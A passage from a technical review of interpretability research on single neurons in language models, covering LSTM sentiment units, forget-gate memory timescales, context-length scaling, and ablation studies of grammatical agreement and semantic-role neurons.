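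In preliminary runs with another programmer's code, a network with 1,024 units and 100-character sequences scored 91 per cent at separating spam from ordinary company email using all units, and 87 per cent using the spam unit alone. The network trained on less than an eighth as many texts as were in the Amazon subset that produced no sentiment unit, though it went through them five times and emails may be longer than reviews. If there is a minimum corpus size, it therefore probably depends on the feature. Spam differs from company email in topic, vocabulary and layout, and a unit that tracks any of these could separate the two. Both sets of emails also came from the same collection, while the sentiment units had to carry over from product reviews to sentences about films.

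For song lyrics, Denk trained networks on 57,650 songs, again for five passes, and found no unit that separated happy songs from sad ones. In the preliminary code, all units together scored 62 per cent and the best candidate unit scored 61. Because both scores are so poor, the small gap between them does not indicate a selective unit. The test set had only 200 songs, so each score is uncertain by about seven points either way. A classifier built for the same lyrics reached only 72.5 per cent, so the words of a song may not reveal its mood very clearly. The lyrics runs are weak evidence about scale, because a larger network might also have failed.

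### Several features in one network

Carvalho looked for units that track parts of speech, which allows a comparison with architecture, width and corpus held constant. He trained a 2,048-unit network on about 518 million bytes of Wikipedia articles, a corpus between the smallest and middle Amazon subsets in size. Training covered each part of the text ten times, for about 310,000 updates. He then labeled each byte of a held-out text with the grammatical tag of its word, or with a separate tag if it was a space, and fitted one probe per tag.

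The results differed sharply between tags. For the base form of verbs, the weight of unit 1961 stood out, and negative values of the unit usually indicated a verb. For adverbs, no unit stood out, and the unit with the largest weight could not identify them. No single unit identified spaces either, but three units together found 94.4 per cent of them (recall), and 93.6 per cent of the bytes they marked as spaces were spaces (precision).

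Spaces are perhaps the simplest and most frequent feature in English text, so if features received their own units in order of simplicity, spaces should have been among the first. They weren't, possibly because the network receives the space as its current input and doesn't have to keep it in memory, whereas it has to keep in memory for several bytes that it is inside a verb.

When the probes classified bytes among all the tags at once, with related tags merged, their accuracy was 87.3 per cent using every unit, 61.7 per cent using three units per tag, and 52.6 per cent using one. The gap of almost 35 points between using every unit and using one per tag is much larger than the 4.8 points for sentiment in Carvalho's other network. Some of this comes from the task, since it is harder to distinguish many tags with a few thresholds than to distinguish positive from negative. But the difference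 between verbs and adverbs is within the same network, so neither its width nor its corpus can explain it, and a claim that networks of a certain size have selective units has to specify the feature.

### Repeated runs and comparisons between studies

The results of a training run depend partly on the random starting weights and the random order of the text, and researchers measure this variation by repeating the run with different random seeds. Denk appears to have trained each combination of settings once. Two runs by Puri and colleagues give a rough idea of the variation, since they used the same batch size and learning rate and differed only in numerical precision. One scored 90.8 per cent on the Treebank and 92.5 on IMDB, and the other scored 91.5 and 91.7. Each was ahead on one test by less than a point, so a difference that small between two widths would mean little without repeats.

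Some differences between runs are unrelated to scale. For example, the sentiment unit had reversed polarity in both reproductions of the 2017 network, which Donnelly and Roegiest took as a sign that such units are artefacts of the network. The reversal is to be expected. If one changes the sign of all the weights that feed new content into an LSTM cell, the cell's value and its entry in the hidden state also change sign, because $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$. If one then changes the sign of every weight applied to that entry, the network makes exactly the same predictions as before. Training is equally likely to produce either version, so about half of all sentiment units should have each polarity. The unit's index is also arbitrary, because swapping two cells together with their weights leaves the predictions unchanged.

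Differences in accuracy are informative, but comparisons between studies can't show where the differences come from. The table gives the accuracy of the probe on all units for the Treebank.

| Run | Width and type | Text | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | 4,096, multiplicative | 82 million reviews, one pass | 1 million | 91.8 |
| Puri and colleagues | 4,096, multiplicative | 82 million reviews, three passes | 55,000 | 91.2 |
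| Carvalho | 2,048, ordinary | 65 million reviews, one pass | 1.9 million | 84.8 |
| Denk, best run | up to 4,096, ordinary | up to 20 million reviews, one pass | up to about 283,000 at the 2017 settings | about 87 |

In the last two rows, Carvalho's network was trained on at least three times as many reviews as any of Denk's but scored about two points lower than Denk's best run. Width is the obvious explanation if that run had 4,096 units, as the trends suggest. The gap is also only about 40 of the 1,821 test sentences, so some of it could be chance. These two rows therefore don't establish that more text makes the representation worse.

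Carvalho also stopped training early, after 22 days and 65 million of the planned 80 million reviews. His learning rate was scheduled to fall to zero by the end of the run, but it was still almost a fifth of its initial value when he stopped. Networks often improve noticeably in the last part of such a schedule, as the steps become small enough for the weights to settle. His final loss was about 1.21 bits per byte. He compares this with about 1.18 for OpenAI's ordinary LSTM, but warns that the two networks differ in width and sequence length.

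Despite all this, his sentiment unit was 80 per cent accurate on its own. Several of the sentences it misclassified contain words that suggest the opposite verdict. For example, it classified as negative both "Sometimes, nothing satisfies like old-fashioned swashbuckling" and a sentence that praises a film for being "gleefully unconcerned with plausibility". A more accurate unit would have to combine such words with their context. We can't tell from the errors whether his network needed more units, more text or the final stage of training to do so.

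These studies support at most a rough range for one feature in one kind of network. Ordinary LSTMs trained for a single pass developed a sentiment unit somewhere between 0.2 and 2 million reviews. Finding a threshold would take closely spaced sizes, repeated seeds and a fixed number of updates. A later study of syntax with 125 networks came closer to such a design, though for a different feature.

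## Sequence length and how far back a unit can track

Denk found that sequence length made little difference to sentiment. This is plausible because sequence length limits only how far back the gradient reaches during training. A trained unit's gates determine how long it holds a value, and they can preserve it for hundreds of bytes even if the network trained on sequences of 100.

### Truncated backpropagation and the carried state

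Training a recurrent network requires working out how each use of a weight affected the losses at all later steps. Backpropagation through time does this by treating successive steps as the layers of one very deep network and going backwards through them. This is impractical for a text of billions of bytes, so engineers cut the text into subsequences and go back only to the start of each, a method called truncated backpropagation through time.

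In a stateful LSTM, the final cell state of one subsequence becomes the starting state of the next. Radford and colleagues did this to imitate backpropagation through the whole text, and reset the state to zero only at the start of each shard. Their average review is 463 bytes long and their subsequences are 256 bytes, so a review of average length contains at least one cut between subsequences. A unit's value carries across the cut unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats it as a fixed input.

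Suppose a review opens with a clearly negative sentence that would help predict a word 400 bytes later. The loss on that word can change how the network reads the stored value and how long it keeps it, but not how it stored the opening, because at least one cut lies between them. The loss can affect how long the network keeps the value because, in the update $c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+\dots$, the derivative of a cell's value with respect to its forget gate is the previous value, however long ago the network stored it. The network has to learn how to store the opening from sentences that lie closer together, but it uses the same weights at every byte, so what it learns there also applies to the opening.

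The shortcut does have a cost. According to *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017), the truncated gradient is biased and can be far from the true one even with long subsequences, and training sometimes diverges as a result. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) gives a condition under which the problem is mild: if gradients fade quickly beyond the network's memory, the bias shrinks geometrically as the subsequences get longer. Along the direct path through one cell, the fading depends only on the forget gate:

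$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_s}=f_{s+1}\,f_{s+2}\cdots f_t$$

The same product is also the fraction of the old value that remains, so truncation removes more of the gradient for units with longer memory.

### How much a forget gate keeps

If the forget gate stays at a constant $f$ and the network writes nothing new to the cell, the cell keeps a fraction $f^k$ of its value after $k$ steps. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) describes this decay with a timescale $\tau=-1/\ln f$, the number of steps in which the value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7.

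| Forget gate | Timescale in bytes | Kept after 256 bytes | Kept after 463 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 46% | 25% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 77% | 63% |

Raising the gate from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than 0.01, makes the memory ten times as long. These figures do not depend on the length of the training sequences. They are simplified, because a real cell's gates change with every byte and its input gate can renew a fading value.

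Mahto and colleagues trained a standard stateful LSTM on about 930,000 words of the Penn Treebank, mostly in sequences of 70 words, and estimated its timescales. These ran up to 150 words, about twice the sequence length, but more than 90 per cent were below 10 words. They then trained a network with the same architecture on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before it, and its timescales clustered around half a word. The long timescales in the first network must therefore reflect the text.

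Ordinary training may still produce too few units with long memories. Mahto and colleagues fixed many of the gates in advance, giving some units timescales in the thousands. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.4 to 59.7, with the largest improvement on rare words, even though the sequences were as short as before. Truncation could explain why the standard network didn't learn these timescales, but so could the small corpus.

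### Cells for quotes, brackets and line length

The best-known units that track information for longer than their training window predate the sentiment unit. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on Linux kernel source code, backpropagating through at most 100 characters. They coloured passages of text by the value of individual cells. One cell started each line at a high value and decreased with every character until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings, or inside the parentheses after an "if", and the value of another grew with indentation depth.

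The line-length cell stays within the gradient's window, since newlines in the novel come about every 70 characters. But in one example the quote cell stays on for about 230 characters, more than twice the distance over which the gradient could connect an opening quotation mark to later text. To keep half its value that long without renewal, the cell would need a forget gate of about 0.997. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones. That is plausible, because a cell that ignores everything except quotation marks needs no information about a quotation's length.

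The researchers don't say whether they carried the state from one sequence to the next, and this could matter. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes the failure of modern recurrent models on long texts to states that they never encountered in training. After a hundred extra training steps with different starting states, including ones that the model reaches in use, the models could handle sequences of 32,000 tokens, although one of them, Mamba-2, had been trained on sequences of 2,048. This evidence concerns prediction and not single units, but it suggests that the range of states in training can matter more than how far back the gradient reaches.

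Karpathy and colleagues chose their cells by eye and report no error rates, so the 230-character figure describes only one cell in one passage. Their gate statistics are less conclusive than they look. A forget gate held at 0.9 would keep only 0.003 per cent of a value after 100 characters, yet they describe cells whose forget gates are almost always above 0.9 as nearly perfect integrators.

In a larger-scale test on the Linux code, Karpathy and colleagues compared the probability their LSTM gave each closing brace with the probability given by a model that sees only the last 20 characters. The LSTM's advantage grew until the opening brace was about 60 characters away, then stayed roughly level. They take this as a hint that the network has trouble with longer distances. But a network that lost track of the brace should lose its advantage, so the plateau could equally mean that the LSTM tracks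 distant braces about as well as near ones.

The best of these networks had only 512 cells per layer, half the width of Denk's narrowest. The Linux corpus had 6.2 million characters, about a fifteenth of the smallest Amazon subset, and no sentiment unit developed on that subset. Training ran for up to 50 passes, which makes up for much of the difference in updates. Even so, a quotation-mark unit evidently needs less width and less text than a sentiment unit, although it needs a more reliable memory.

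### Which features need a long memory

An opening quotation mark is a single character, and nothing in the text after it indicates that the quotation is still open, so the network can't recover the value if the cell loses it. A reviewer, by contrast, usually expresses sentiment repeatedly, often in short phrases, as the high score of the three-word baseline on IMDB suggests. Even a 100-byte subsequence will often contain two such phrases, which is enough for the network to learn that one unfavourable phrase makes another more likely.

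A sentiment unit can also be useful without retaining a whole review. Radford and colleagues found that their network did relatively worse on whole documents than on sentences, and suggest that a byte-level model relies mostly on the last few sentences. They don't report the unit's gate values, but a gate near 0.99 would have this effect. If the unit sums evidence over the text, the last 256 bytes of a long review would then have about 92 per cent of the total weight. The unit's final value would still indicate the sentiment of most reviews, but it would be unreliable when the sentiment changes partway through, and sensitive to any words appended at the end.

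Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured memory directly by giving a trained LSTM the same passage after different beginnings and recording how long each unit's activation continued to differ. In a word-level network, about 70 per cent of the 635 units they could measure lost half the difference in under three words, and about 13 per cent took more than seven. A unit that tracks syntax took about seven words to lose half the difference, and two units for grammatical number took about three.

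The three-word timescale may be short because the shared passage began after a comma and "and", where a new clause often starts and the network may no longer need the old subject. It would need to remember the subject for longer when the verb comes much later. Most units also retained little of the earlier text if it ended in a full stop. Memory in these networks therefore depends on what is still needed to predict the text, which a single timescale per unit doesn't show. A sentiment unit would have to retain information across full stops, but Chien and colleagues studied networks trained on Wikipedia, where sentiment is much less useful for prediction than in reviews.

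The difference between local and distant features also appears in transformers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences that included nested brackets. The last three bracket characters and the identity of the task accounted for nearly all the variation in the model's internal vector at most positions, but almost none of it where the model had to match a distant bracket.

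### How much context a corpus can teach

A longer window is useful only if the corpus contains enough examples of what distant text predicts. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, turned this idea into a scaling law. For two tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$ at distance $d$, they define the correlation

$$C_d(\mu,\nu)=\Pr(X_i=\mu,\,X_{i+d}=\nu)-\Pr(X_i=\mu)\Pr(X_{i+d}=\nu)$$

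which is how much more often the pair occurs than it would by chance. Its typical size falls with distance roughly as $d^{-\beta}$. An estimate from $N$ training examples has random error of order $N^{-1/2}$. Correlations are therefore detectable only up to the distance at which the two are equal:

$$d^*\sim N^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and Wyart conjecture that a model trained on $N$ examples can't extract useful information from beyond $d^*$, however long its window is.

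They derived the result for an artificial grammar in which hidden symbols generate pairs of lower symbols, level by level, down to the visible tokens. Correlations between more distant tokens reveal higher levels. In one version, learning each further level took 64 times as many examples and roughly doubled the usable context. They also changed the visible tokens below a hidden symbol without changing the symbol. As the corpus grew past the predicted sizes, the internal representations of convolutional networks stopped reacting to this change, so the networks had come to encode the hidden symbol.

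Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on characters from Shakespeare's plays and from Wikipedia, using windows of different lengths. For each window length, the loss fell as the corpus grew and then levelled off, at a larger corpus size for longer windows. In Shakespeare $\beta$ was about 1.4, so doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much text. Rescaling the corpus size by $d^{2\beta}$ brought the loss curves together, as the theory predicts.

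*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to word-like tokens and to GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models. On simple stories and Wikipedia articles, $\beta$ was close to 0.9, so doubling the usable context takes about three and a half times as much text. The theory also predicted how fast the loss falls with corpus size, with no parameters fitted to the loss curves. But the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, and the researchers leave open whether the law holds for corpora of trillions of tokens and windows above 100,000 tokens.

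If the theory applied to Denk's LSTMs, the hundredfold increase from 0.2 million to 20 million reviews would have lengthened the usable context about fivefold at the Shakespeare value of $\beta$. A longer training sequence might then have helped only with the larger corpora. This is a guess, because the theory predicts the loss and the recovery of hidden symbols, not the behavior of single units. Even the test on convolutional networks compared whole sets of channels, so a hidden symbol could have been spread across all of them.

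The limit may also be less strict than the conjecture implies. Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks can exceed it on artificial data because they apply the same weights at every position. An LSTM also applies the same weights at every step, and the quote cell's success at 230 characters suggests that a rule learned at short range can sometimes substitute for long-range examples.

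### Context length in transformers

A standard transformer passes no state from one context window to the next, so a token outside the window can't affect any unit. Within the window, attention connects distant positions directly, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through a long product of forget gates.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained transformers with different context windows and measured how selective their neurons became. Dravid and colleagues examine how selectivity changes with model size, not window length. The closest experiment, in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. For Pythia-160M, the median coefficient for how strongly features persist was 0.122 when the autoencoder was trained on 32-token sequences and 0.151 when it was trained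 on 512-token sequences. The language model itself did not change, and the features were combinations of units rather than single neurons.

Transformer neurons can still respond to a wide stretch of text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found at least 100 such neurons in the first layer of a model. They receive input from attention heads whose weights fall off slowly with distance, so many earlier tokens each add a little to their activation. This resembles the running sum in an LSTM cell, except that the model recomputes it from the tokens in the window.

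A transformer therefore has less need to keep a unit active. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that autoencoder features for concepts often activate at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly across a passage. If single neurons behave the same way, how long a neuron stays active would be a poor measure of how far back a transformer can track a feature, though it is a natural measure of memory in an LSTM.

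## What removing or changing a unit shows

An accurate single-unit probe leaves open whether other units carry the same feature and whether the language model uses the unit. Each question needs its own experiment:

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does the unit carry the feature? | Fit a probe on that unit alone |
| Do other units carry it too? | Fit a probe on all the units except that one |
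| Does the model use the unit? | Change the unit inside the model and measure its predictions |

If two units carry the same signal and the model uses both, removing either one may change very little. A small drop in performance after ablating a unit inside the model can therefore mean either that the model does not use the unit or that it has a substitute. A large drop is good evidence that the model uses the unit.

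### Taking the sentiment unit away from the probe

Donnelly and Roegiest ran both kinds of probe experiment on the published weights of the 2017 network. They used 70 per cent of each labelled dataset to fit the probe, 10 per cent to tune it and 20 per cent to test it. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Inputs to the probe | Treebank | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
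| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered the probe's score by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three collections and raised it by 0.11 points on the Treebank. Donnelly and Roegiest take the increase as a sign that the unit can hinder classification, but it is a gain of only about two test sentences.

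They also left out each of the 4,096 units in turn. The best probe scored 92.15 per cent on the Treebank, and the unit it left out did only slightly better than chance on its own. With thousands of attempts on the same test sentences, luck alone could produce a best score a few tenths of a point above the baseline. Leaving out several of the apparently harmful units together didn't improve the score substantially, which also suggests luck.

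The other units also carry sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest report that some of them perform about as well as the sentiment unit when tested alone, although its weight in the probe stands out. When they removed units from the probe, highest weight first, accuracy did not fall to the sentiment unit's level until about 100 units were left. They also fitted 1,000 probes on random sets of 100 units. Most scored higher than the sentiment unit, whose score was in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has a 2.4 per cent chance of including the sentiment unit, so nearly all of these probes excluded it.

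But 100 units against one is an uneven comparison. Suppose a unit's values for positive and negative texts form two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The best threshold then classifies a fraction $\Phi(d/2)$ of the texts correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $n$ units make independent errors, a linear probe on all of them has a combined separation of

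$$d_{\text{all}}=\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_n^2}$$

An accuracy of 88.5 per cent requires a separation of about 2.4. A hundred units with a separation of 0.24 each would together reach that accuracy if their errors were independent, although each alone would be right only 55 per cent of the time. Units in one network don't make independent errors, so real units would have to be somewhat better than that. Even so, the random sets could beat the sentiment unit without containing any unit that would count as selective.

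Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies outside the sentiment unit. Their results support this and contradict the suggestion by Radford and colleagues that one unit holds almost all of it. They also conclude that the unit is unnecessary for effective classification, which is true of the probe but doesn't mean that the unit is unnecessary to the language model. They removed the unit only from the probe's inputs, so it was still active in the network at every byte. Some of the other units may therefore carry sentiment only because they receive it from the sentiment unit through their gates.

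The results therefore show that the sentiment unit is redundant, not that it is unused. The reviews that Radford and colleagues generated with the unit's value fixed suggest that the network does use it. To test whether the other units carry sentiment independently, one could hold the sentiment unit at its mean while the network processes the labelled texts, then fit a new probe on the remaining 4,095 units.

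### What one appended word does to the readout

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how much the probe depends on the end of a text. When they added "Wonderful" to every test sentence in the Treebank, accuracy with all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. The probe must have classified nearly all the negative sentences as positive. Adding "Terrible" lowered accuracy to 72.16 per cent. A reader might also hesitate over a negative sentence that ends in "Wonderful", so the change in the text may explain part of the drop with that word, but it hardly explains a fall to near chance.

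Longer reviews were more robust. On IMDB, where texts are about ten times as long, adding one "Wonderful" lowered accuracy by only about a point, to 91.16 per cent, but adding ten lowered it to 50.30 per cent. This is consistent with a running estimate that gives most weight to recent text.

Averaging each unit over the whole text made the probe much less sensitive to the ending. It scored 89.13 per cent on the Treebank with "Wonderful" added and 88.03 per cent without. Averaging lowered accuracy on ordinary short texts, though on IMDB it did slightly better than using the final values (92.82 against 92.28). It also gave more units large weights, so how far one unit stands out depends partly on how the researcher summarises the text.

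### Number units inside a language model

The best evidence that a language model uses single units comes from tests of grammatical agreement. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a word-level LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units each. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and counted it correct if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet". Guessing would score 50 per cent. They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn and repeated the test with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

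Two units had an exceptional effect. Removing unit 776 affected only sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 affected only those with singular subjects.

| Start of the sentence | Unit removed | Intact model | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| the boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
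| the boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |

On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Ordinary text probably has too few sentences in which singular and plural conflict to reveal every such unit.

When the network reads the subject, each unit's input gate opens and its cell stores the subject's grammatical number. The input gate then stays mostly closed and the forget gate stays near 1, which keeps the second noun from overwriting the stored value. Unit 988 takes a strongly negative value for a singular subject and stores little for a plural one. Fixing it at zero therefore hardly changes its state when the subject is plural, so the damage is limited to sentences with singular subjects.

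The same network also encodes grammatical number redundantly. Removing either unit made no substantial difference when the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two adverbs, as in "the boy probably greets". The units mattered when the gap was longer, even without a second noun. With "openly and deliberately" before the verb, removing unit 988 lowered accuracy for singular subjects from 98.7 to 82 per cent, and removing unit 776 lowered it for plural subjects from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent. Lakretz and colleagues fitted a classifier to all the units except 776 and 988, and it could still predict the subject's number for several words. But its predictions reversed at the second noun, because these units track the most recent noun. They identified ten such short-range units, and removing all ten damaged agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of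 ten.

Whether a unit has a substitute can depend on the sentence. Other units can replace units 776 and 988 over short distances, but they give the wrong answer when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The two long-range units nearly always encoded the correct grammatical number even when the model chose the wrong verb, possibly because the short-range units outweighed them. A unit can therefore carry the right information and influence the output without determining it.

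### The same search in Italian and French

The English result may have been specific to one network, though the researchers say they replicated the main findings with other random seeds and settings. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 Italian networks of the same design, trained on the same 80 million words and differing only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units in each network by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to ten.

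Removing a single unit never brought an Italian network down to chance. In the published Italian network, removing the most important unit lowered accuracy for plural subjects from 94 to 75 per cent. But in all 20 networks, agreement with a plural subject across a singular noun fell to chance after fewer than four units were removed. Average performance reached chance after two removals, less than 0.2 per cent of the 1,300 units. For grammatical gender, average performance was near chance after three.

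When the researchers removed more units, agreement with plural subjects fell below chance, so the networks usually chose the singular verb. The networks seem to default to the singular and use these units mainly to mark plural subjects. A unit's importance therefore depends both on how well it tracks the feature and on what the model predicts without it.

Because there were so few long-range units, Lakretz and colleagues also predicted a particular kind of error. In "the boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the network has to store the grammatical number of "boys" while it also tracks that of "father". If the long-range units already hold the number of the outer subject, none should be free for the inner one. The Italian network handled the outer verb in such sentences but fell below chance on difficult versions of the inner verb. This evidence came from an intact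 network, so an ablation study alone couldn't have provided it.

In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) tested French gender agreement in eight networks they had trained on Wikipedia, each with two layers of 650 units. They used phrases such as "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where the adjective must match the feminine "robe" and not the masculine "sac". In each network they found between one and five units whose removal significantly damaged agreement, by more than 40 per cent in some constructions with an intervening noun.

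The size of these drops matters more than their number. A drop counted as significant if it was more than three standard deviations below the mean. If the effects of 1,300 harmless ablations followed a normal distribution, one or two would pass that threshold by luck, but they wouldn't bring accuracy close to chance level. Some of the French ablations did. Agreement with feminine nouns suffered far more than agreement with masculine ones, which again suggests that the masculine is a default that needs no dedicated unit.

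### Selective units that a network can lose

The agreement units are both selective and important, but these two properties don't have to go together. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the connection in image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

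where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation for all the other classes. The value is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if its mean activation is the same for every class.

The researchers fixed units at zero and compared the increase in the network's loss with each unit's selectivity. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Selectivity was therefore a poor predictor of a unit's importance, and in the second network more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers.

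Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same structure on CIFAR-10, varying the random seeds, the order of the data and the learning rate. They removed units in random order and found that the networks that did worst on new images lost accuracy sooner. Networks that had to memorise random labels were also more fragile. The likely reason is that memorising many unrelated examples takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing units at random is more likely to remove something the network uses.

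Donnelly and Roegiest cite this work when they say that relying on interpretable neurons may be a sign of overfitting. That claim is too strong for the sentiment unit. The fragile image networks depended on many units, interpretable or not, and the sentiment network read each review only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for their networks' output classes, and they say it is unclear whether the results extend to units that respond to features. In the agreement networks, at least, a few highly selective units are essential.

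They also found that fixing units at their mean activation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks than fixing them at zero. The choice can matter in language models too. For unit 988, zero is close to the normal state when the subject is plural, whereas the unit's mean over all sentences would be a weak signal for a singular subject.

### Semantic roles in transformers of different sizes

The agreement studies all used layers of the same width. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four transformers of different sizes on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They studied semantic roles, such as the agent (who performed an action) and the time (when it happened). The models had to mark the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?" The score is F1, which here measures the overlap between the marked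 words and the correct ones.

The researchers looked for role-selective neurons by finding the main patterns of variation in the MLP activations and keeping those that distinguished between roles. They took the neurons that contributed most to these patterns, up to 20 per layer. They then set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, trained the damaged model on the question task, and measured the change in F1 for that role in percentage points. The parameter counts below exclude the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors.

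| Parameters | Layers | Units per MLP layer | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2 | 512 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| 3.2 million | 4 | 1,024 | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | 6 | 2,048 | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | 8 | 3,072 | +14.4 | −4.9 |

Removing agent neurons hurt the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models develop redundant or interfering representations and that the ablation removes the interference. Removing time neurons hurt models of every size.

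Most of these numbers are too uncertain to support a trend. The scores suggest test sets of 104 agent examples and 41 time examples, since every agent score is a multiple of 1/104 and every time score a multiple of 1/41, to within rounding. The paper's percentages for the two roles imply the same counts out of 500 examples. If so, the agent effects in the three smaller models come from two or three examples each, and the time effects from one or two. Only the 14.4-point increase, from 10 correct answers to 25, is large enough to take seriously, and it comes from a single training run.

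The models also performed very poorly in this experiment, with an overall F1 of 2.2 to 7.6 per cent before ablation. The fully trained versions scored 44.6 to 65.8 per cent on the whole validation set. Griffiths and Musolesi note that the low scores come from a different subset of examples, but that hardly explains so large a difference. When a model answers so few questions correctly, an ablation can easily raise its score by changing which words it tends to mark. The largest model also had not finished learning when its pre-training stopped, so it differs from the others in more than size.

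Training after the ablation is a separate problem because the model can learn to represent the role with other neurons. The experiment then tests whether the original neurons are necessary for learning the task, not whether the intact model uses them. Griffiths and Musolesi avoided this in tests on existing models by keeping the language model fixed, training only the part that marks the answer, and then removing the neurons without further training. They repeated each test with five random seeds and compared it with removing random neurons, which had almost no effect.

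In GPT-2, removing agent neurons lowered F1 by 9.4 points at 124 million parameters but by only 0.8 at 355 million. In Pythia, removing them changed F1 by −8.3 points at 70 million parameters, −1.5 at 160 million and +0.5 at 410 million. The last figure has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it is consistent with no effect. These tests provide reasonable evidence that the effect of removing agent neurons shrinks as models grow. They don't confirm that the effect reverses, although the paper describes them as replicating the reversal.

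The effect of removing neurons doesn't always fade as models get larger. In GPT-2, removing time neurons lowered F1 by 0.5 points in the smaller model and by 3.9 in the larger one, so the larger model depended on them more.

### Whether redundancy grows with width

These studies don't establish that wider networks are more redundant, although wider networks have more room for duplicate units. The sentiment network has 4,096 units and plenty of redundancy, while the agreement networks have 1,300 units and depend on two or three of them, but the studies also differ in the feature and the kind of ablation. The narrow English network was redundant for short-distance agreement, so redundancy can vary while width stays the same. The English, Italian and French studies show that a few critical units develop reliably across random seeds, but all 29 of their networks have 650 units per layer, so they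 can't show what happens at other widths.

Removing agent neurons has less effect in larger models. This is the most direct evidence that redundancy grows with size, but it has at least two other possible explanations. One is the limit of 20 neurons removed per layer, which is 3.9 per cent of a layer in the smallest of the four purpose-built transformers and 0.7 per cent in the largest. If wider layers have more agent neurons, the same limit leaves more of them in place. This probably doesn't explain the whole decline in GPT-2. If the same limit applied there, the share of neurons removed fell by only a quarter between the two sizes, while the effect of removing them shrank by more than nine-tenths.

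The method may also be worse at finding the right neurons in larger models. In the purpose-built transformers, the two strongest patterns of variation in the final MLP layer accounted for 19.2 per cent of the variance in the smallest model and 7.3 per cent in the largest. If agents no longer stand out in the main patterns, the selected neurons may be less specific to agents. Removing them would then do less harm, even if the model still depended on a few other neurons.

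Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole attention and MLP layers, one at a time, and counted how many were needed to make up 80 per cent of the total effect on agent scores. The number rose from 2.3 in their smallest model to 7.3 in their largest, which they interpret as a shift to a more distributed representation. But the smallest model had only 4 layers, while the largest had 16. As a share of all layers, the number fell from 58 to 46 per cent, so the effect became slightly more concentrated relative to the size of the model.

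To test the effect of width alone, one could train networks of the same depth on the same corpus, for example LSTMs with 325, 650, 1,300 and 2,600 units per layer, using several random seeds for each width. As in the Italian study, one would then count how many units have to be removed before plural agreement falls to chance. If that number stayed at two or three, wider networks would be no more redundant for this feature. If it rose, one could check whether it rose as fast as the width.

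## Where more data stops adding much

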